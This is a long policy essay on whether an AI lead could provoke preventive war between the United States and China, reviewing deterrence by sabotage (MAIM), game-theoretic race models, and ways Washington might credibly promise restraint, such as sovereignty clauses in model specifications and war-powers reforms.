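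In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to estimate the shifts in power that states could have anticipated. They found that conflict became more likely as the anticipated shift grew. This is the most direct statistical support for the commitment problem, though a researcher's forecast can differ from what leaders expected at the time. The underlying measures of power are also weak. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel showed that the standard ratio of two states' capabilities was barely better than guessing at predicting who would prevail in a military dispute. A measure they built from the same data using machine learning did much better. Studies that relied on the old ratio may therefore have missed real effects of shifting power.

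Todd Sechser's statistical work, summarised by Cebul and his colleagues, bears more directly on assurances. He found that states were more likely to resist a demand from a challenger that was nearby, had attacked them before or could easily project power. All three make further demands more likely, so states may have resisted because they feared that more demands would follow if they gave way. Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot prove this was the reason. A survey can measure the fear directly, and the Americans surveyed about China showed the same pattern, which makes his interpretation more plausible.

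### Why players fight more often than states

In the laboratory, people facing a shift in power went to war more often than not, while great powers in the same position usually cut back. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters chose settings in which the theory predicted war. Quek's players knew exactly how far power would shift and could not look for allies, rearm or wait for their rival to run into trouble. A war destroyed 4 of the 10 points at stake, whereas a war between nuclear powers could destroy nearly everything either side was fighting over. The 77 percent figure is useful for comparison with the 20 percent figure, but it is almost no help in estimating how often real states will attack.

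A disagreement about large shifts is harder to settle. MacDonald and Parent argue that states retrench more when they decline further, while Bell and Johnson associate larger expected shifts with more conflict. Both can be right, because if a bigger shift doubled the risk of conflict from one percent to two, retrenchment would still be the usual response. The first study also measures losses of economic rank that have already happened, while the second measures military shifts still to come. A government that expects to fall behind can still fight, but it may have no good chance to do so after it has fallen behind. The danger for a rising state would then be greatest early, before its rival has adjusted to its new position.

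It is uncertain whether leaders would follow the models more closely than students do. Tingley's players moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience, so those with a long future rejected more offers. If leaders understand their situation better than students, they may be more prone to preventive war when power is shifting. Yoder and Haynes think experience might also make leaders better at recognising honest cooperation, but they cite some reason for doubt. In a study by Alex Mintz and colleagues (2006), military officers were more reluctant than students to do nothing and gathered less information before choosing.

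## Whether an AI lead could provoke a preventive attack

Britain lost ground to the United States over decades, which gave its government time to choose its enemies and get used to the change. Some people who work on AI expect a much faster shift in power. They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, could soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. The first state to get there might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep them in place. A rival that believed this would have an extreme motive for preventive attack, because it would expect to decline steeply and never recover.

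### Who would have to reassure whom

The United States is ahead in AI. If its lead grows, it is the rising state and China is the declining one, even though Chinese models keep improving. Washington would then have to convince Beijing that it will not use its lead to attack or coerce. If China closes the gap and looks likely to pull ahead, the roles reverse.

It is unclear how long the American lead in AI will last. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. But the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) notes that Chinese companies have been releasing increasingly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download.

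A lead of a given length matters more when technology advances faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier rate. These are forecasts, and they don't directly concern military power.

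Chinese leaders do not seem to see themselves as close to defeat. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

American statements are less calming. A congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The AI company Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and said that AI would soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. A Chinese government that came to believe such claims would have good reason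 to fear an American lead. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. AI was also on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House that September, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

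Belief in a decisive AI lead spread before there was much analysis of how rivals would react. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". He made the claim in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and concluded that the United States had to win.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a government seeks a decisive lead through sole control of superintelligence, rivals that see this will sabotage the project, or even attack it, before it succeeds. Since every government can foresee this, none should try. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and combines it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading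 and to stay competitive. It also argues that a state would act if a rival seemed about to lose control of a superintelligence, since that too would threaten the state's own survival.

MAIM does not depend on knowing a rival's type, since a benign state that races for dominance meets the same response as an aggressive one. But restraint based on fear lasts only as long as the other side can carry out its threat. Shifrinson finds the same problem in American restraint toward the Soviet Union. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The leader therefore has a reason to shorten the period in which it is vulnerable, and its rival has a reason to strike early.

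Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one state overpower the others, a race for it carries a serious risk of war between great powers, unless rivals don't realise what is at stake, the racing state keeps its project secret, or rivals think they could win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. On their reasoning, a close race is less likely to provoke an attack than a large lead, because a rival with a fair chance of winning would rather keep racing. An American lead of three months might therefore be safer than one of three years.

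They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. So the leader has a selfish reason to hold back. Both arguments start from a premise held by people who favour racing, that such a system would give a decisive advantage. If that premise is wrong, states have less to gain from racing and less reason to attack.

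### Why an attack may still be unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their four variables, which resemble Levy's, are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as armed attack.

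The framework is verbal, but extending the earlier rule for attacks on a suspected weapons programme shows how the variables combine. A state attacks if

p × h × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival's project will shift power greatly, h the chance that the rival would then exploit its strength, s the chance that an attack would stop the shift, L what the state would lose if its fears came true, and C its expected loss from the attack and whatever follows.

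Suppose L is 1, p and s are both 0.5, and h is 0.8. The left side is then 0.2. A limited strike with an expected loss of 0.1 looks worthwhile, but a wider war with a loss of 0.3 does not. If the rival spreads out and protects its data centres, so that s falls to 0.2, the left side drops to 0.08 and even the limited strike no longer looks worthwhile. Reassurance that lowered h from 0.8 to 0.3 would have about the same effect. Between nuclear powers C could be close to 1, and then an attack would be justified only if p, s and h were all close to 1 too.

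Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe that a strike would stay limited. Burdette and Demelash, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), warn that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they foresee a permanent loss of power to enemies bent on destroying them and think they can prevent it without a general war. A more pessimistic commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that in a winner-takes-all race leaders may think losing their sovereignty is worse than nuclear war, so the prospect of mutual destruction no longer deters them. But a government that started a nuclear war to keep its sovereignty would probably lose both its sovereignty and much of its population.

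Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first mover's lead lasts. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state can expect to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, yet few would defend not telling them. Reassurance is difficult for a similar reason, since a leader who tells voters that AI will determine the fate of nations can't easily tell a rival that it has nothing to fear.

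### Preserving a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This differs from the usual picture, in which the trailing state attacks the leader.

The rule suggests why they could be right. Before anyone has AGI, a government has to guess whether a rival's project will work and what the effects will be. A government that already has AGI knows much more about both. If AGI has strengthened its forces, it can also expect to suffer less in a war. But it has less at stake, because losing a monopoly may mean parity with the rival rather than subjection to it. Suppose p is now 0.9 and L only 0.4, with h and s unchanged. The left side is 0.14, so the state attacks if its military lead has cut its expected loss from war to 0.1, but not if that loss is still 0.2.

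When a state with AGI is about to lose its monopoly, it is the declining power, and the rival that is catching up has to reassure it. If the United States got AGI first, China might need to convince Washington that a second AGI would not seriously harm the United States. Reassurance from Washington would matter most before the United States got AGI, while Beijing still feared an American monopoly.

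American analysts already discuss attacks on a Chinese project. CNAS wants policymakers to rehearse when and how Washington might act to block a Chinese AGI. Stokes thinks that in an extreme case the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war. In another conflict, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Although a think tank's recommendations are not government policy, they give Chinese officials who read them a reason to hide or protect their computing power.

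### The atomic monopoly of 1945–1949

The closest precedent for an AGI monopoly ended without an attack. The United States alone had atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. President Truman never adopted that policy. In 1946 his government offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused inspections while the Americans kept their bombs.

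A preventive war would also have been very hard to win. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The decline also did not look imminent, because American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In terms of the rule, s was low, C was high and there was no obvious deadline.

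The American nuclear monopoly supports Burdette and Demelash's view that even a monopolist will usually hold back. It is a weaker test of their comparison between the two kinds of war, because it never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union. Officials in Washington gave preventive war more attention after the monopoly ended, as Eisenhower's 1953 letter shows. An AGI monopoly would be more tempting to use if it brought usable military superiority within months. But China could already retaliate against American cities with nuclear missiles, whereas Stalin had no way to strike the United States.

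Soviet spies obtained details of the American atomic bomb that helped Soviet scientists copy it. Some analysts expect espionage to shorten an AI lead too. That would give the leader a reason to act quickly, but it would also make an attack less useful, because destroying a rival's data centres would leave its engineers' knowledge intact.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The danger of preventive war between the United States and China depends heavily on whether AI could remove the victim's ability to retaliate. People who fear this imagine AI that finds submarines and mobile missile launchers, or runs an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem underlies much of this debate, doubts that AI could do this. In an essay on the nuclear revolution in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House with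 RAND, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, C stays very high, and AI could shift power a long way without making war worthwhile.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate and that moving first will gain a state less than people assume. CNAS similarly argues that a state must apply AGI to particular tasks, more cheaply than the alternatives, before it gains wealth or influence. New weapons still have to go through procurement and production. Each delay gives a rival time to respond by means other than war.

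Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, and existing tests are imprecise. Each side may therefore think it would win. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has weakened it.

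A rival can also mistake a gesture of restraint for a threat. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation cannot show how often this would happen, but it is a reason for caution about models that assume both sides interpret a signal the same way.

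Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing: being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. They conclude that the United States should work to improve AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. This advice makes sense partly because, in their judgment, China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States would only need to avoid giving it a reason to start. The argument is weaker if that judgment is wrong or if China is just waiting for more chips.

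### RAND's game models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision to race rather than to attack. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. The winner gets a larger payoff than the loser, who still benefits by adopting the technology later. Accelerating affects who wins but makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. Both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks.

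In an invented example of such a race, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries accelerate or neither does, they have equal chances of winning, but a country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time. Any AGI produced by accelerating harms both countries equally.

| Choices | Payoffs if the harm is 1 | Payoffs if the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
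| Only one accelerates | 8 for that country, 4.4 for the other | 5.6 for that country, 2 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 3 each |

With a harm of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they end up with 6 each instead of 7. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With a harm of 4, each country does what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or accelerating. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries tend to accelerate when the first mover's advantage outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

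Reassurance can help only in the second situation, where each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In the first, a country would accelerate even if it knew its rival would be careful. A shared understanding of the risks is therefore more valuable than a promise, and Abraham and colleagues expect the incentive to race to persist until countries base their coordination on common knowledge of those risks. The model leaves out differences in power between the two countries, so neither is in decline when the game begins.

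*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, also models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the model the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI, and each addition makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play resembles those of Fearon's model and Tingley's experiment, in which a longer future made conflict more likely. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

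The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In their numerical example, both countries choose restraint whatever the other does once the shared harm exceeds 9. This contradicts the RAND models less than it appears to, because the disagreement is mostly about how much harm a hurried AGI would do and how much a state would gain by having it first. Game theory can't settle either question. These models show which beliefs lead to which outcome, but they don't give a probability of war.

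### Mazarr's alternative and the defence of MAIM

Mazarr thinks MAIM would create the instability it is meant to control. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Poor intelligence is also a problem for any attempt to limit AI. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", as he and two colleagues wrote earlier. He adds that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace then, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to attack first.

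His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Because discoveries will need testing and factories will take time to build, no state would gain complete dominance at a single moment. He expects the more immediate dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own.

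The plan has four parts. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington would support this by being open about its policy and visibly restrained in using new capabilities. Second, the United States would gather better intelligence on AI programmes abroad. Third, it would keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Fourth, and most important, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the AI race or slowing it.

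Mazarr concedes that the pledges would not be enough alone, because the two countries trust each other too little. A government that planned to attack would sign them as readily as one that did not. Resilience is more dependable because it lowers s in the rule above, whatever either side intends. But it can undermine reassurance. Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the American AI system while offering China transparency, and the more a country hides, the harder it is for a rival to tell a modest programme from a bid for dominance.

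The argument depends heavily on the assumption that progress will be gradual. A tenfold acceleration, which many experts in the 2023 survey considered plausible, would leave rivals much less time to adapt, although the delays in testing and production that Mazarr describes might prevent it. He accepts that his plan has to allow for leaders who believe in a sudden leap, whether or not one is coming.

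Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their defence rests partly on a claim from the original paper, that MAIM describes the superpowers' current position as well as recommending a policy. If AI projects are easy to sabotage and a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, the danger of attack exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine. A promise not to attack would be hard to believe from a state that expected to lose everything by keeping it. In that situation, governments would do better to make clear what would provoke them than to leave each other guessing.

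*Superintelligence Strategy* identifies the threshold as the point when AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds the next. That is more specific than "superintelligence", but it may not be much easier to recognise. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering. A government that treated the first signs of automation as its trigger would already have had grounds to attack, but waiting until AI had replaced every human researcher might leave it unable to do so.

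## Promising not to use an AI advantage

In defending MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja assumed that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could earn that trust. Under their proposal, the United States would have to convince other states that it would not threaten their survival ("trampling") even if it had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). It would not have to slow its AI research or share the results.

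They are not sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, and they present restraint as one option to weigh against others. They also answer the complaint that reassuring an adversary concedes too much. A preventive war would badly hurt the United States even if it won, and to avoid one it would give up only the ability to trample its adversaries. At times during the Cold War, American planners chose nuclear forces that favoured stability over the capacity to win.

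A rival may hold back from preventive war without trusting the United States completely. Suppose it rates the harm of being trampled at 10 and the harm of a preventive war at 3. If it expects a war to succeed, it attacks only when it puts the chance of being trampled above 0.3. It will be trampled only if a decisive strategic advantage is possible, the United States gets one, and an American government chooses to use it. If the rival puts the first chance at 0.5 and the second at 0.6, its chance of being trampled is at most 0.3, and it holds back even if it is certain that American intentions are bad. If it puts both at 0.9, it holds back only if it puts the chance that the United States would use its advantage below about 0.37. The United States therefore has to do more to reassure its rivals as its AI becomes more impressive.

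The promise is also too narrow to solve the commitment problem. It removes the declining state's largest fear, which is for its survival, but a peace that doesn't threaten its survival can still be bad enough to give it a reason to attack. If the United States kept its promise but used its lead to extract concessions worth 4 to the rival, a rival that was sure of this would still prefer a war in which it lost 3.

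### Two obstacles

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the power shift problem. The United States would have to keep its promise in a future where it is far stronger than it is today. As with any rising state, how it acts now is weak evidence of how it will act then. Financial penalties also deter less, because if AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that would hurt the country now might be trivial by the time it is tempted to break its promise.

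The type shift problem is a more acute form of Copeland's worry about future governments. Nobody in any government has held the kind of power a DSA would give, so a rival has no earlier conduct to judge by. It may assume that such power would corrupt the people who gained it.

A large enough penalty might solve the first problem, but the second requires one that later leaders cannot remove and would still care about.

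### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest use Quek's four kinds of costly signals, which differ in when the state incurs a loss and whether keeping its promise reduces that loss.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | If it keeps the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | At once | It has still paid | The expense of mobilising troops |
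| Instalment | Later | It still pays | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | At once | It gets the payment back | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking the promise |

Quek's example of a reducible cost concerns threats. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but recovers some of the expense if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse the incentive, so that the state recovers its payment by leaving its rival alone.

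### What the penalty has to be

The game has two states. The first will acquire a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) unless the second attacks beforehand. The first state is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained state gains nothing from using the DSA against its rival. The first state knows its own type and chooses whether to make a promise and how large a penalty to attach to breaking it. The second sees the promise and decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the first state gets the DSA and then keeps or breaks its promise.

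Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive state, each side loses 3 in a preventive war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is m.

| What happens | Restrained state gets | Aggressive state gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −3 | −3 |
| Peace, and the state keeps its promise | 0 | 0 |
| Peace, and the state breaks its promise | −m | 10 − m |

An aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, m, is at least 10. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival has no reason to attack. The rival cannot learn from the promise which type it faces, but it does not need to know. A penalty of 9 does no good in this game, because an aggressive state still gains 1 by breaking its promise.

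The penalty of 10 is more than three times the loss from the war itself. If dominance is worth more than avoiding a war between great powers, only a penalty worse than such a war will hold an aggressive government back. Ordinary political embarrassment is far less severe. Patell and Guest, like Yoder, doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish one another in later dealings, but a state with a DSA might no longer care about those. Some penalty would remain, since the country would have to rule over others by force when it could have prospered as an admired leader, but Patell and Guest think this is probably too small to deter it by itself.

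In the basic game, a promise cannot show the rival which type it faces, because an aggressive state would make the promise too. It would be attacked and lose 3 if it declined, whereas promising avoids the attack and lets it get at least 0 by keeping its word.

Patell and Guest then assume that only the aggressive state fears its rival may catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. It counts this as a loss of r. The two types now separate if two conditions hold. For the aggressive state, breaking a promise must be no better than war, so 10 − m can be at most −3, and m must be at least 13. Keeping a promise must also be no better than war, so r must be at least 3. A restrained state then promises and is left in peace, while an aggressive one refuses and is attacked.

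Separation therefore does not avert war with an aggressive state, because the rival learns that the state is aggressive and attacks. The outcome is more peaceful when both types promise under a heavy enough penalty, even though the rival learns less. The fear of wasting an advantage also makes that outcome harder to reach. If r is 2, an aggressive state loses 2 by keeping its word, so the penalty has to be 12 instead of 10.

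### Why expensive gestures do not help

Suppose instead that the state makes a sacrifice at the start that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. Preventing an attack saves a restrained state 3, so it will sacrifice up to 3. An aggressive state saves the same 3 and gains the chance to seize 10, so it will sacrifice up to 13. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Only an aggressive state would find a sacrifice of 5 worthwhile, for example, so making one is a poor way to reassure anyone.

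The signal still fails when the aggressive state's fear of an unused advantage is added. Instalment costs fail for the same reason: the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise. This result is more pessimistic than Kydd's, because an aggressive state's later gain is now everything at stake.

The result depends on assuming that peace is worth zero to both types. A restrained government that expected more than 10 from peaceful progress would be willing to sacrifice more than an aggressive one, if the aggressive one did not also prize that progress. That is possible, but a rival would have to know it, and rivals can't see what a government values.

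Reducible costs, which a state recovers only by keeping its word, work better. If a state puts down 10 on those terms, an aggressive state has no reason to break its promise. The arithmetic is the same as for tying hands, but the penalty doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing and able to impose it. The weakness is the size of the deposit. Who could keep the deposit from a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a question for the more speculative technical proposals.

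### When aims can change

Patell and Guest model the type shift problem by assuming that a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p before it gets its decisive strategic advantage. A rival that would lose 10 if trampled and 3 in a war refrains from attacking only if p is at most 0.3.

A penalty of 10 that restrained an aggressive government today would also restrain one that became aggressive later, if both valued dominance at 10. The danger comes from a later government that values dominance at 20 or has found a way to avoid the penalty, so p is best understood as the chance of such a government.

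Even a small annual risk adds up. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of such a government coming to power and staying, the cumulative risk passes 30 percent in the seventh year. But the promise only has to last until the rival catches up. A rival that expects to do so in four years faces a risk of about 19 percent, which is low enough for it to wait. A temporary promise could therefore be enough if the American lead is short, but stretching that lead as far as possible would make the same promise inadequate.

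### Sovereignty in a model's instructions

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin now. None would be enough alone, but they hope a combination might be.

One proposal concerns model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how it intends its AI to behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their models to refuse requests that violate it. The training is imperfect, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can undo it cheaply. Patell and Guest think including the principle would still have some value as a signal.

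They would add internal government rules on who may use a model without the clause, audits whenever someone removes it, and a public process for changing it. Breaking the promise would then take more steps and involve more people. Money spent on making models follow their specifications would be a weaker signal, since developers want obedient models anyway.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of this idea. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court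 to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

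Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned attacks on another country's sovereignty. But a developer can make a sovereignty clause work only by influencing how its model behaves when the government uses it, and the Pentagon treated that influence as a danger. A Chinese official who followed the case would have reason to expect the American government to demand a version of the model without the clause, or find another supplier.

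On a more favourable reading, the Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits, not to limits as such. If so, it could accept a clause that the government had written or Congress had required. Such a clause would also be better evidence of the government's intentions, because a rival learns mainly about the company from a clause that the company writes on its own initiative.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on Chinese military reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the game of Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, they would treat a company's promise as the state's until the state broke it.

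The word "sovereignty" is also ambiguous. Beijing regards Taiwan as a matter of Chinese sovereignty, while Washington has armed the island for decades. A model that refused to help violate China's sovereignty might, on Beijing's definition, have to refuse to help defend Taiwan. More generally, Patell and Guest expect that a state able to bind itself will give its adversaries a reason to demand further commitments. They would limit the promises to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but the case of Taiwan suggests that the two sides could disagree about what is reasonable.

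### Giving Congress more control over force

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it first. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. Administrations have found ways around these limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". In 2018 the Trump administration argued that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense, and it similarly claimed that it did not need approval when it bombed Iran's nuclear plants in 2025.

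Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, whether or not it uses nuclear weapons. They warn that the wording of this requirement matters. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a first strike by AI systems, which could take only an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

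Covert action leaves another gap. A president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, however, he can limit notice to eight congressional leaders, and he can renew that limit after 180 days. He can also skip prior notice, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a deadline, abolishing the renewal and extending notice to the committees on armed services and foreign affairs.

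They treat these reforms mainly as a way to raise the political penalty for breaking a promise, which achieves little because no such penalty comes near 10. A real congressional veto could do more by stopping the attempt, even if the president's aims and the penalty he faces stay the same. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a future president would want to use a DSA against it, and a 0.5 chance that Congress would block him. The the chance that the DSA is used against the rival then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold at which the rival attacks.

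The rival would have to believe that the president could not ignore Congress, and the record since 2011 gives it little reason to. The veto also gives no protection if Congress supports the attack. Even so, a statute is probably the best of these measures against the type shift problem, since a president can revoke his predecessor's memorandum in a day but needs both chambers to repeal a law. It is also the hardest to get. Bills to reform war powers failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023, and those that give Congress the most authority are the least likely to pass.

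The Pentagon could act faster on its own by adopting a no-first-strike policy in its standing rules of engagement or revising its directive on autonomous weapons. A later administration could undo either change just as quickly. An emphatic new policy might also lead other governments to suspect that the Pentagon knew of AI weapons they didn't know about.

### Secret programmes and the people who run them

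The weapons a rival would fear most are likely to be secret. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes, and the secretary of defence can "waive" normal reporting on some of them, so that only a few members and staff of Congress learn of them. Patell and Guest propose forbidding waivers for programmes that derive weapons from AI. They also propose that the Pentagon declare it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee these programmes, join talks with foreign governments.

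This would help Congress more than Beijing. A foreign government could read the new rule but could not attend the briefings, so it would have to trust members of Congress to object publicly if they learned of plans for a first strike. Members are bound to secrecy, and many of them might approve of the plans. A ban on waivers for AI weapons also implies that there are AI weapons worth hiding, or soon will be, and Patell and Guest admit that this could intensify the race or even raise the risk of preventive war. They think the gains outweigh that risk because the rule would be only weak evidence that a DSA was near, but in that case it would probably also be only weak evidence of restraint.

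Appointments are easier for a rival to see. A president could fill senior posts, especially those overseeing secret programmes, with people whose careers show a commitment to the measured use of force. But a rival may know little about an official's convictions, and the official's career can't show how he would act with a DSA, because he has never held one. The president can also dismiss him. A rival can learn something from appointments about the present government's intentions, which it can often judge in other ways, but almost nothing about the next government's.

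### What the two governments have said to each other

Diplomacy is the only one of these measures that is well under way. Patell and Guest think that talks can do more than convey promises. Officials who repeat the same aims over several years provide some evidence that they mean them. Talks can draw attention to benefits that a rival would share, such as new medicines, and so make American progress in AI look less like a pure loss to that rival. They also help the United States find out whether its assurances are working and whether anyone is considering an attack. Regular meetings renew the promise as governments change. But a diplomat can make a false promise as easily as a true one, so Patell and Guest regard talks as a complement to binding measures.

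The talks on AI that Trump and Xi called for in May 2026 began that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington the same month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Because the talks are part of trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them just when the two sides most need to talk.

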